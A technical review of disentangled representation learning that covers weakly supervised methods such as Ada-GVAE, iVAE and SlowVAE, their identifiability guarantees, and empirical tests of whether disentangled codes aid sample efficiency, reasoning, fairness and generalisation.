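- **Training.** Add a penalty that pulls one coordinate towards each labelled factor, using 90 per cent of the labels. Use the remaining labels to choose among 36 such models.

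The penalty is −Σᵢ [zᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]. Here zᵢ is the value of factor i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is the encoder's mean for coordinate i, mapped into the same range. The penalty is smallest when rᵢ = zᵢ.

Selection worked with only 100 labels if the score was MIG or DCI disentanglement. Both generally correlated well with scores computed later from 10,000 images. SAP was less reliable because it requires training a classifier for each factor. For example, 100 images cannot include all 183 types of car in Cars3D. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores could not be used because they require new images with a chosen factor held fixed.

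Training on the labels did better still and won 70.5 per cent of the trials with 100 labels. Going from 100 to 1,000 labels tended to improve training but not selection. On SmallNORB, an encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images.

Locatello and colleagues then made the labels worse on purpose:

| Labels for 100 images | Trials won by training rather than selection |
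|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% |
| Rounded to at most five values per factor | 64.8% |
| Each label has a 10 per cent chance of being random | 67.5% |
| Only two factors labelled | 50.0% |

Rounding the labels or adding noise to them did little harm, whether they were used for selecting models or for training. Leaving factors unlabelled did more. With MIG as the selection metric, training on labels for two factors beat using them only for selection in just 34 to 48 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method, so selection is the safer use of such labels. Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely.

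The training penalty also assumes that the order of a factor's values is meaningful. To test this, the researchers scrambled the order, so the smallest size might come between two large ones, for example. With 100 labels, training with the penalty had beaten selecting models by MIG in 54 to 65 per cent of comparisons, but after scrambling it won 31 to 40 per cent. Some factors break the assumption even without scrambling, such as shape, which has no natural order, and orientation, which is circular. Checking the prediction errors on held-out labels for each factor should reveal this problem.

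No theorem supports these results. A hundred labels do not determine how the encoder behaves on unlabelled images, so the outcome still depends on the VAE's bias. Selecting among the 36 runs helps only if at least one of them is good.

### What labels, matched pairs and rankings guarantee

Shu and colleagues studied what extra information can guarantee without help from the model's bias. They considered three kinds of information about a chosen factor, such as size. Labels give the object's size in each image, matched pairs are images known to show objects of the same size, and rankings identify which of two images shows the larger object.

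All three provably have the same effect. If a model reproduces the joint distribution of the images and the extra information, its size coordinate is consistent, meaning that redrawing the other coordinates never changes the size. But none of the three makes the coordinate restricted, so changing it may change more than size.

This is surprising for labels, and their counterexample shows how it happens. Suppose an object has a hue, given as an angle, and a position anywhere on a disc. A rival generator takes a hue and a point on the disc, colours the object correctly, and then rotates the point about the disc's centre by the hue angle to get the object's position. A disc looks the same after any rotation, so the images have the right distribution and the hue labels fit perfectly. But changing the hue coordinate now moves the object, so the point (0.5, 0) puts an object with hue 0° on the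 right and an object with hue 90° at the top.

Information about the other factors can prevent the hue coordinate from affecting them. If the position coordinates are consistent too, the hue coordinate cannot affect the position. Pairs in which only the hue changes would also work, because they make the hue coordinate restricted. Pairs that share size and shape, together with pairs that share shape and colour, make the shape coordinate consistent by itself. This rule for combining pairs requires that the possible combinations of factors form a connected region, with no gaps that block the way from one combination to another.

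Consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated in 864 models trained on Shapes3D with information about particular factors, although that information guaranteed only one of the two properties. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias. They suspect that it led other researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. Labelling may often be enough in practice, but it is safer to measure both properties. Models trained with pairs or rankings for every factor had consistently high MIG on five data sets.

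The guarantee also requires the model to match the distribution exactly. One of six experiments that combined two kinds of pairs contradicted the theory, and Shu and colleagues traced the failure to a training setting that kept the generator from fitting the data.

### Pairs that share unknown factors

Matched pairs require someone to know which factor the images share. Between two nearby frames of a robot arm video, some joints have moved and others have not, but nobody has recorded which. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that pairs like these frames can still be enough to learn a disentangled representation.

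They assume that the first image comes from factors z, and that the second comes from the same factors after k of them, chosen at random, have received new values. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The factors are independent and continuous.
2. The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
3. The number k is the same for every pair, and is known.
4. For every factor, there is some chance that two pairs drawn at random have only that factor in common among the ones they share.

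Any model that has this structure and reproduces the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change.

The proof starts with pairs of images that share one particular set of factors. A correct model must have d − k coordinates that stay the same between the two images. A coordinate that mixed a shared factor with a changed one would change, so the code must split into a shared block and a changed block. The scrambled code from the impossibility theorem does not split this way, because lowering only its first factor moved both coordinates. The proof then compares pairs that share different sets of factors. If some pairs share size and shape, and others share shape and colour, the overlap isolates shape.

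Taken literally, the fourth condition excludes some of the most informative data, such as pairs that differ in only one factor. With five factors, any two such pairs have at least three unchanged factors in common. But the changed block then contains a single factor, which the first part of the proof has already isolated, so the conclusion should still hold if every factor changes in some of the pairs.

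The training algorithm, Ada-GVAE, does not need to know k. For each pair of images it takes five steps:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussians for every coordinate.
2. For each coordinate i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between its two Gaussians.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence: τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. Treat every coordinate with δᵢ < τ as shared. Replace its two Gaussians with a single one that has their average mean and average variance.
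5. Draw a code for each image, decode both, and update the networks with the β-VAE objective summed over the pair.

With divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.05, the threshold is ½(3.0 + 0.05) = 1.525. Three coordinates fall below it, so the algorithm treats them as shared and averages each one across the two images. Only the third coordinate keeps a separate value for each image, so the network has to use it to encode whatever differs between them.

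The threshold fails if every factor has changed, because it always treats at least one coordinate as shared unless all the divergences are equal. It can also miss a small change that accompanies a large one. For example, if two factors have changed and the divergences are 0, 0, 0.8 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.5, and the algorithm averages away the smaller change. Locatello and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the rule always finds the right k once the encoder is disentangled.

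Even so, the rule worked well in a large study. The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and the robot photographs of MPI3D. They chose among the models trained on pairs by reconstruction loss, which requires no labels. The adaptive models scored consistently higher than the unsupervised ones, and remained competitive even when the researchers used full labels to pick the best unsupervised models. The usual VAE weight of β = 1 was best in most cases, which suggests that training on pairs replaced the heavy penalty used in other methods. Results were better when fewer factors changed within a pair.

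Wrong information about the pairs was worse than none. The original GVAE relies on information about which factors changed. When that information indicated one change but several had occurred, its scores dropped, especially on data sets with many factors. Exact information about a single changed factor generally improved scores on MPI3D.

The researchers made all their pairs by redrawing known factors independently. In real video, some factors, such as the positions of an object and its shadow, may always change together. Pairs cannot separate such factors, and the code may combine them in any way. One warning sign is a group of coordinates that nearly always change in the same pairs.

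### A recorded condition

Many data sets record something besides the observation itself, such as the day, the patient or the class of an image. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such an auxiliary variable u can make the factors identifiable although nobody has labelled them. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, replaces the fixed prior p(z) with one that depends on u:

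p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) p(z₂|u) ⋯ p(zₙ|u).

The factors must be independent within each condition, but they may be correlated in the data as a whole.

An example with two independent Gaussian factors shows why conditioning on the time of day breaks the rotational symmetry. Both factors have variance 1 in the morning, but in the afternoon the first has variance 4. The morning codes form a round cloud, which a 45-degree rotation leaves unchanged. The afternoon cloud is elongated, so the same rotation produces two coordinates that each have variance 2.5 and have a correlation of 0.6. This violates the model's assumption that the factors are independent at each time of day.

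If only the means differed between morning and afternoon, both clouds would stay round and any rotation would fit both. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that Gaussian factors remain mixed in this case. Any rotation would also fit if both variances always grew by the same proportion.

The general theorem needs nk + 1 distinct conditions, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters that describe each factor's distribution. Five Gaussian factors need 11 conditions if their means and variances both vary, or 6 if only their variances vary. The conditions must also differ enough that subtracting one condition's parameters from those of each of the others gives nk linearly independent vectors. This fails if any factor has the same distribution in every condition.

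The proof compares the log-densities of an observation under two models that fit the data equally well, for each condition. The term for the mixing function's Jacobian is the same in every condition, so subtracting one condition's log-density from the others removes it. This leaves linear equations between the two codes' statistics, which for a Gaussian are zᵢ and zᵢ². Under mild extra assumptions, these equations allow the two codes to differ only by reordering and coordinate-wise changes.

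Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial time series with five sources and 40 segments, using the segment number as u. Its MCC was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE, whose priors did not depend on the segment, failed to recover the sources. The researchers had designed the test data to meet the theorem's assumptions. They first claimed that the theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in that proof.

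With real data, the doubtful assumption is usually that the factors are independent within a condition. For example, patients with the same diagnosis differ in age, which affects many factors at once. A researcher can check for this by measuring whether the learned coordinates are correlated among observations with the same u.

### Time

A time series comes with an auxiliary variable at no extra cost. Time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, has three steps:

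1. Cut the series into segments.
2. Train a network to recognise which segment each observation came from.
3. Apply linear ICA to the features that the network has learned.

Training a classifier to predict which segment an observation came from makes it possible to recover the sources, up to coordinate-wise changes, if their distributions vary enough from segment to segment. The best possible classifier's output depends on how probable the observation is in each segment, and those probabilities depend on the sources. The learned features are then a linear mixture of functions of the individual sources, which linear ICA can separate.

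A network can sometimes classify the segments accurately without recovering the sources, so high accuracy is not evidence that it has separated them. Khemakhem and colleagues built a series in which the average of one observed variable shifted so much between segments that this variable was enough to recognise them. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the sources. The iVAE did recover them, because it has to model the whole distribution of the data.

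SlowVAE learns from how scenes change from one frame to the next. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), which introduced it, presents evidence that changes in natural scenes are highly sparse, meaning that most factors barely change between frames while a few change a lot. SlowVAE builds this sparsity into its prior with a Laplace distribution, which penalises the absolute size of each coordinate's change.

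The prior selects the axes because it penalises the absolute value of each change. If an object moves one unit to the right, a code with separate coordinates for horizontal and vertical position changes by 1 and 0, a total of 1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates change by about 0.71, a total of about 1.41, so the prior favours the original code. A Gaussian prior would penalise squared changes, which add up to 1 for both codes, so it would not distinguish between them.

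The paper proves that the factors are identifiable up to order and sign. This guarantee is stronger than the iVAE's because it rules out stretching part of a coordinate, which would alter the sizes of its changes. The proof requires the true changes to follow the assumed distribution, and the paper leaves the consequences of a mismatch to future work. For example, if most objects in a video move diagonally, SlowVAE would tend to learn the diagonals in every run, because they give the sparser code.

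### Interventions

The theorem behind Ada-GVAE assumes independent factors, but real quantities often affect one another. In the resistor circuit, raising the temperature also raises the resistance, but setting the resistance directly does not change the temperature. A method designed for independent factors would tend to encode the temperature and the difference between the actual resistance and the value predicted from the temperature, because each intervention then changes only one coordinate. This code preserves all the information about both quantities but has no coordinate for resistance itself.

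Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can identify both the causal variables and the structure connecting them, even without labels for which variable the intervention changed. Their implicit latent causal models are VAEs that learn the causal structure without searching through possible graphs one by one. On simple images, including images of a simulated robot manipulating objects, the models reliably found the structure and separated the variables.

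According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), the result requires data in which every variable is at some point the only target of a perfect intervention. Such an intervention sets the variable at random and cuts it off from its usual causes. All other sources of chance must also stay the same between the two observations. For this reason, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) calls such pairs "strong supervision", although the 2022 paper has "weakly" in its title. A simulator can produce these pairs by replaying a scene with one change, but two photographs taken a minute apart rarely qualify, because the light or the wind will have changed as well.

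### Experiments and actions

Scientists usually know which experiment they have performed. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to separate the fixed properties of a physical system. Different experiments, or actions, reveal different properties without changing them.

In their example, one experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, mg, which depends only on its mass m. Another measures the force on it in an electric field, qE, which depends only on its charge q. A third measures both forces. A representation is minimal if every coordinate is free to vary, every coordinate has at least one experiment that uses it, and the outcome of each experiment determines all the coordinates that experiment uses. The codes (m, q) and (m², 2q) are both minimal. The code (m, m + q) is not, because predicting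 the electric force takes both coordinates, and the value of that force alone does not determine them both.

Their theorem states that any minimal representation separates the coordinates that several experiments share from the rest. With all three experiments, mass and charge each get their own coordinate. Without the purely electric one, (m, m + q) is also minimal, because the only remaining experiment that involves charge determines both coordinates. Mass still has its own coordinate, but the other coordinate may mix charge with mass.

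So the factors depend on the choice of experiments. If the second experiment measured the object's acceleration in the electric field instead of the force on it, the result would depend on q/m, and the minimal code would contain that ratio rather than the charge.

Muñoz-Gil and colleagues built a VAE called VAIR to learn such codes. It has two encoders. One reads the observation and outputs the means of the coordinates. The other reads the action and outputs their variances, so it can make a coordinate too noisy to use whenever the experiment does not need it. Their argument that training leads to a minimal representation is heuristic, and they support it with numerical experiments.

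Other actions do change the state of the world, as when a robot pushes an object. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, studied this case for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the next representation, rather than the next image, from the current representation and the action. Accurate prediction alone does not separate the factors, because a rotated code can be just as predictable. Their training loss is

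−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λH(zₜ),

where aₜ₋₁ is the action and H is entropy. The entropy term stops the encoder from giving every image the same code, which would be trivial to predict.

Liu and colleagues proved that this loss recovers d factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change, if there are at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, and the factors' next values must be independent given the previous state and the action. For five factors the theorem requires 11 actions, the same number of conditions that the iVAE needs when means and variances both vary, because the action here serves as u. The Gaussian version also has a similar limitation, since actions that shift the average outcome but never alter its variance do not meet the condition, however many there are. In the experiments, recovery on artificial systems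 held up under moderate violations of the assumptions, and recovery also improved on visual benchmarks.

Varied actions are not always enough for recovery. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) tested systems in which the actions were random and independent of the state. Recovery still depended on the dynamics, and improved as the spectra of the predictable signal's components became more distinct. Recorded behaviour adds another difficulty, because a driver who always brakes at red lights provides no data on what happens without braking.

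### Matching the method to the information

| Available information | Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for 100 to 1,000 images | Selection by MIG or DCI disentanglement, or an added training penalty | None proved, but reliable on four image data sets | The labels cover the factors that matter |
| Labels, matched pairs or rankings for one known factor | Distribution matching, as in Shu and colleagues | The factor's coordinate is consistent, but not necessarily restricted | The model fits the images and the extra information exactly |
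| The same information for every factor | Distribution matching | Full disentanglement | As above |
| Pairs that differ in a few unknown factors | Ada-GVAE | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change (for known k) | Independent factors that do not always change together |
| A recorded condition, such as a class or a day | iVAE | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change | nk + 1 sufficiently different conditions, with independent factors in each |
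| A time series whose statistics vary | Time-contrastive learning, then linear ICA | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change | The segments differ enough, and the classifier finds no shortcut |
| Video | SlowVAE | The factors, up to order and sign | Sparse changes that follow the assumed distribution |
| Observations before and after interventions | Implicit latent causal models | The causal variables and their structure | Each variable is sometimes the only target, and no other chance influence changes |
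| Outcomes of known experiments on fixed properties | VAIR | Properties that several experiments share are separate from the rest, if training finds a minimal code | The experiments depend on different sets of properties |
| States that change under known actions | JEPA with an entropy term, as in Liu and colleagues | The factors, up to order and coordinate-wise change | 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects |

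## Testing whether disentanglement helps

Recovering the factors is rarely the final goal. Bengio and colleagues expected disentangled codes to let models learn new tasks from few labels. Later researchers hoped the codes would also make predictions fairer and help models handle unfamiliar combinations of factors. In experiments, disentangled codes have led to faster learning and better transfer in some settings. But encoders and decoders often fail on unfamiliar combinations, even when the code for familiar images is almost perfectly disentangled.

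### Learning from fewer labels

In their 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled codes make a simple task easier to learn. The task was to predict each factor from the code, using either logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees. For each model, they divided the average accuracy after training on 100 labelled images by the average accuracy after training on 10,000. A ratio near 1 means 100 labels are almost as good as 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

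Locatello and colleagues warned that few of their models were well disentangled, so a better set of models might give a different result. The ratio can also be higher for a less accurate code. A code that gives 45 per cent accuracy from 100 labels and 50 per cent from 10,000 has a ratio of 0.9, while one that gives 72 and 90 per cent has a ratio of 0.8.

Accuracy itself rose with disentanglement on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the relation was weak or absent on the other data sets. Even where it held, the cause is unclear. If a VAE fails to record orientation, a classifier can't predict orientation from the code, which lowers the average accuracy. The code also gets a MIG of zero for that factor, which lowers its disentanglement score. Both scores fall even though no coordinate mixes factors. Codes with high disentanglement scores may therefore do better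 because they hold more information, or hold it in a form that is easier for a classifier to use. This confounder affects nearly every test of whether disentanglement helps.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much readability can matter in models of atoms and molecules. Predictors recovered geometric information from the codes of one network, PaiNN, with an R² of 0.30 after 50 labelled examples. They reached only 0.26 on the codes of another network, SchNet, even with 2,000 examples. The paper calls PaiNN's codes "linearly disentangled", but it measures how well a linear function can read the information, not whether each factor has its own coordinate.

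*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports ratios like those of the 2019 study. With 100 labels on Shapes3D, its method kept 89.0 per cent of the accuracy it reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for the rival method DyGA. All the methods compared aim to disentangle, so the comparison lacks an entangled code as a control.

### Abstract reasoning

Predicting single factors may be too easy to show a benefit. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and six candidate answers. One to three factors stay constant along each row. For example, if the objects in each complete row share a colour, the right answer must match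 the colour of the other two objects in its row.

The researchers trained 360 VAEs without labels on modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. They then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on the codes from each VAE, 3,600 in total. Each solver trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles at every step. For roughly the first 20,000 steps, solvers with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement and accuracy were no longer strongly correlated.

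The benefit was therefore faster learning, and it lasted for about 640,000 puzzles. Van Steenkiste and colleagues call this the few-sample regime, although it is far more than the hundred labels used in the earlier test. With enough training, a solver can apparently learn to work with an entangled code.

To check whether the amount of information explained the result, they compared the disentanglement scores with the VAEs' reconstruction error, since a code that has lost information gives poor reconstructions. In the first 20,000 steps, the best disentanglement score predicted the solvers' accuracy much better than reconstruction error did, but by the end reconstruction error was the better predictor. This is good evidence that the form of the code mattered early on. It doesn't fully rule out readability as an explanation, because reconstruction error measures how much information a code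 holds, not how easily a simple predictor can extract it.

The result also depended on the metric. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with early accuracy, but MIG and SAP correlated only weakly. The first two scores are computed by holding a factor fixed and checking which coordinates stay the same, which is close to what the puzzles require. Other metrics might correlate better with accuracy on other tasks.

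Locatello and colleagues later repeated the Shapes3D experiment with codes learned from pairs of images, and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes. They ranked these models by reconstruction loss, which in this setting correlates with both disentanglement and information, so we can't tell from their result which of the two produced the benefit.

### Fairness

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its predictions have the same distribution for every value of a sensitive attribute. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, measured departures from this standard as

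unfairness = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ|s)),

where ŷ is the prediction, s runs over the |S| values of the sensitive attribute, and TV is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Locatello and colleagues proved that even an optimal classifier can be unfair when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent. Suppose each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an image shows only whether at least one of them is 1. When at least one is, the target is 1 with probability 2/3, so the best guess is 1. The classifier therefore always predicts 1 when the sensitive attribute is 1, and half the time when it is 0. It predicts 1 for 75 per cent of images overall, and each group's rate differs from that by 25 points, so the unfairness is 0.25. No code could repair this example, because the image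 lacks the information needed to determine the target.

They reused the 12,600 models from the earlier study. For every pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute, and trained boosted trees on 10,000 labels for the target alone. The "sensitive" attributes were properties such as an object's size, not attributes of people. Unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets. On every data set, it was lower for codes that were more disentangled, by every disentanglement score except Modularity. DCI disentanglement was the score most strongly related to unfairness.

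Accuracy is a confounder here. If each image determines its factors, a classifier that makes no mistakes is perfectly fair, because its predictions equal the target, which is independent of the sensitive attribute. All the unfairness then comes from errors, so codes that allow fewer errors will tend to be fairer.

Locatello and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each model with the five others closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted the neighbours' average disentanglement and unfairness from the model's own scores, then correlated the differences. The correlation weakened but mostly remained. The exceptions were Modularity, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and four of the six scores on SmallNORB. The adjustment used accuracy averaged over all factors, so two models could count as equally accurate even if one had lost information about position and the other about colour.

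The link with accuracy can also help in choosing a fairer classifier. Among classifiers trained on different codes for the same task, the most accurate one was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2 per cent of trials. Choosing by accuracy requires labels for the target but not for the sensitive attribute. The study does not establish what happens when the target and the sensitive attribute are correlated, as they often are in real discrimination.

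### New combinations of factors

An image can be unfamiliar to a model in several ways. In interpolation, a factor takes a value between those in the training data, such as a medium size after training on small and large objects. In recombination, each value appeared in training, but the combination did not. In extrapolation, a factor takes a value outside its training range. Disentangled codes seem most likely to help with recombination, since a model with separate coordinates for shape and position might be able to draw any shape in any position.

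Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by leaving combinations of factors out of the training data from dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, then had them reconstruct the missing images. All the models succeeded when only a small group of similar images was missing. None succeeded when a whole range of combinations was missing, or when they had to extrapolate. The degree of disentanglement didn't affect whether the models succeeded, but it did affect the kind of error they made. When the missing image had a square in a position where the training images had none, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, and disentangled models drew a familiar shape.

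Training on reconstruction alone might not be enough for a decoder to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also trained models on a task that requires combining them. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as to take the shape from the second image and everything else from the first. These models also learned highly disentangled codes, but they still failed the harder tests. The table gives the reconstruction loss on dSprites, where lower is better.

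| Test | Left out of training | Loss in training | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination, small gap | Small ellipses in one corner, at a third of the orientations | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination, large gap | All squares in the right half | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The loss on new images in the first row is probably low because small ellipses cover few pixels.

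Failures like these could come from the decoder, the encoder or both. Montero and colleagues tested the decoder by removing the encoder and supplying the true factors directly. The decoder's average loss was lower than that of the full models, but even with this perfect code it drew the wrong shape for the missing combinations.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, showed that encoders fail too. They trained models on the two-image task, typically reaching disentanglement scores above 0.95. For combinations missing from training, the encoder produced codes shifted towards those of familiar combinations. The same happened when they trained an encoder without a decoder to output the true factor values. It also happened when they trained a decoder on every combination, froze it, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing.

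The models in the 2022 experiments did handle unseen combinations of floor and wall colour well. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn a separate rule for each region. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they interact. It can disentangle the training images without learning that interaction for combinations it has never seen.

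Some of the evidence about encoders is positive. Tonnaer's thesis tested a VAE based on the symmetry definition of disentanglement alongside more traditional models. All of them performed poorly in the harder settings, but the symmetry-based encoder often still mapped unseen combinations to sensible places in the latent space when the decoder could not generate them.

### A wider comparison

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, compared 17 approaches, including β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and ordinary supervised networks, using more than 2,000 models. They trained each model on about 30 per cent of the images, then tested how well it predicted the factors in the rest, which required interpolation, recombination or extrapolation.

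Interpolation and recombination were largely successful on Shapes3D, but on the robot photographs of MPI3D, every approach did much worse than on a random split. The success on Shapes3D fits Montero and colleagues' explanation, because Schott and colleagues never held back combinations by shape, and many of the remaining factors in Shapes3D are colours of separate surfaces.

When the models had to extrapolate, they usually predicted a value closer to the training average than the true value was. For example, a model trained on small and medium objects would underestimate the size of a large one. The models still predicted the other factors fairly accurately, as long as only one factor was outside its training range.

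The disentanglement methods did worse than the supervised networks. Among the disentanglement methods, higher DCI disentanglement tended to come with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63), though this varied between data sets and splits. Schott and colleagues computed the DCI score on test images as well as training images. An encoder that fails on the test images will tend to have both a lower score and worse predictions, so part of the correlation may come from including test images in the score.

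They also replaced the learned codes with ideal ones that contained the true factors, possibly reordered or with their signs flipped. A predictor trained on these ideal codes generalised almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. So a predictor can handle new combinations of factors if its code remains correct, but a learned encoder often does not produce a correct code for these combinations.

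Other tests also found that disentanglement scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles new combinations of factors. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that Montero and colleagues and a separate study with random splits both found no relation, or even an inverse one, between the two in VAEs. It argues for representing each factor with a vector instead of a single number. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred VAEs and tested whether classifiers could recognise new pairings of shape and size from their codes. Accuracy was generally low and often no better than guessing. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still described the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

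### Ignoring an irrelevant change

Disentanglement has a better record when a predictor only needs to ignore a change. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images of a three-jointed robot finger that pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. Half trained on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Separate predictors then learned to read the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the models' codes.

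In the first group of tests, the encoder had been trained on cubes of eight colours, but the predictors had been trained on only some of them. In one case, the predictors were trained on red cubes and tested on the other seven colours. Predictors made fewer errors on the new colours when the code was more disentangled. This makes sense because a change in the colour coordinate does not affect a predictor that uses only the position coordinate. In an entangled code, a new colour can shift the coordinates that the predictor uses.

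The relation was strong for boosted trees but mild for neural networks. Trees are sensitive to the choice of axes, but a neural network can learn to combine coordinates and undo some of the mixing. Only the models trained on pairs became fully disentangled, so part of the relation may also come from the extra information in the pairs.

The benefit shrank when the images were new to the encoder as well. Disentanglement still helped the trees somewhat on simulated cubes in four unseen colours, but its effect was minor at best on 1,809 photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the training images helped significantly in both cases, and with noise some models located the real cube to within 5 per cent of its range on each axis. If the encoder will be used on new kinds of images, making it robust may therefore help more than disentangling its code.

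### Correlated training data

Most of these tests use training data with independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, by Frederik Träuble and others, instead used data in which pairs of factors were correlated, and the learned codes reflected the correlation.

This can harm later predictions. If most large objects in the training data are red, a model may use one coordinate for "large and red". A predictor that reads size from this coordinate will then overestimate the size of small red objects. It will also be unfair if colour is the sensitive attribute. Träuble and colleagues found two remedies, training on pairs of images or correcting a finished model with a few labels. Schott and colleagues add that, on Shapes3D, predictors built on the correlated codes generalised about as well as the disentanglement methods in their own comparison.

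The robot data of Dittadi and colleagues contain a natural correlation, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The best models trained on pairs seemed to correct for it: changing one coordinate of the code at a time moved the fingertip straight through solid objects. Such a code separates the factors well, but anyone using it to generate realistic scenes must exclude the impossible ones.

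### Where theory predicts a benefit

Whether a disentangled code helps depends on the predictor that uses it. Suppose a code has m coordinates, and a task depends linearly on only k of them, with weights w. Rotating the code by a matrix R changes the weights to Rw. The task is still linear, but nearly all m weights are now nonzero.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which a rotation does not change, so its predictions are exactly the same before and after the rotation. It therefore gains nothing from having the factors on separate coordinates. The lasso favours solutions with few nonzero weights, so it does better on the original code. In standard theory, the lasso's prediction error with n labels is (k log m)/n times the noise variance, up to constant factors, and that of ordinary least squares is m/n times the noise variance. With m = 100, k = 2 and n = 200, these multiples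 are about 0.05 and 0.5.

In 2023 Sébastien Lachapelle and others used this connection to argue that disentangled codes improve generalisation when the predictors are sparse. They also proved that, under certain conditions, learning the code that allows the sparsest predictors recovers the factors up to order and scale. Many tasks must share the code, and each must depend on a small subset of the factors, with enough variety among the subsets. A mixed code would then need extra weights for some of the tasks. This method requires labels for many tasks.

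*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports a similar result. Its network learned symbol-like codes by training on many tasks at once. Small classifiers were then trained to make new distinctions, using either those codes or the original entangled inputs. The classifiers trained on the codes generalised better, and the gap widened in a harder test. With 100 training samples, they reached an AUROC of 0.987. However, the network had learned the codes using labels for the earlier tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disentanglement.

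*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) takes another theoretical approach, deriving what successful generalisation implies about representations. It concludes that classifiers that learn from some combinations of factors and succeed on the rest must have linear, orthogonal representations. Roughly, this means that each factor adds its own vector and that vectors for different factors are perpendicular. Those vectors need not lie along the coordinate axes, so a rotated code would qualify even though it would fail most disentanglement metrics.

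### Designing a fair test

The cleanest way to test whether a code's format matters is to change only the format, for example with the random rotation Nelson and colleagues used on cell images. A researcher can scale the coordinates of a disentangled code to equal variance, then train the same kind of predictor with and without the rotation. A linear function can recover the factors equally well from either version, so the comparison controls for both readability and the amount of information. A researcher who has to compare separately trained models should match them on how well each factor can be predicted, not only on the average.

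Task performance can't be used as a measure of disentanglement in such a comparison. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information image and speech models contain about each factor, and separately measured how they arrange that information. Models with similar task performance could differ substantially in how they arranged it.

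The test should include at least one predictor that favours single coordinates, such as a lasso or boosted trees, and one that does not, such as ridge regression. If only the first kind benefits, the advantage depends on the user's choice of predictor. The test should also include predictors trained on the true factors, to show how much a perfect code could help, and a network trained directly on the images with the same labels, to show whether a separate code is worthwhile. It should report absolute accuracy at several sample sizes, because a ratio can make a poor code look good and testing at only one size can miss a benefit that fades with more data.

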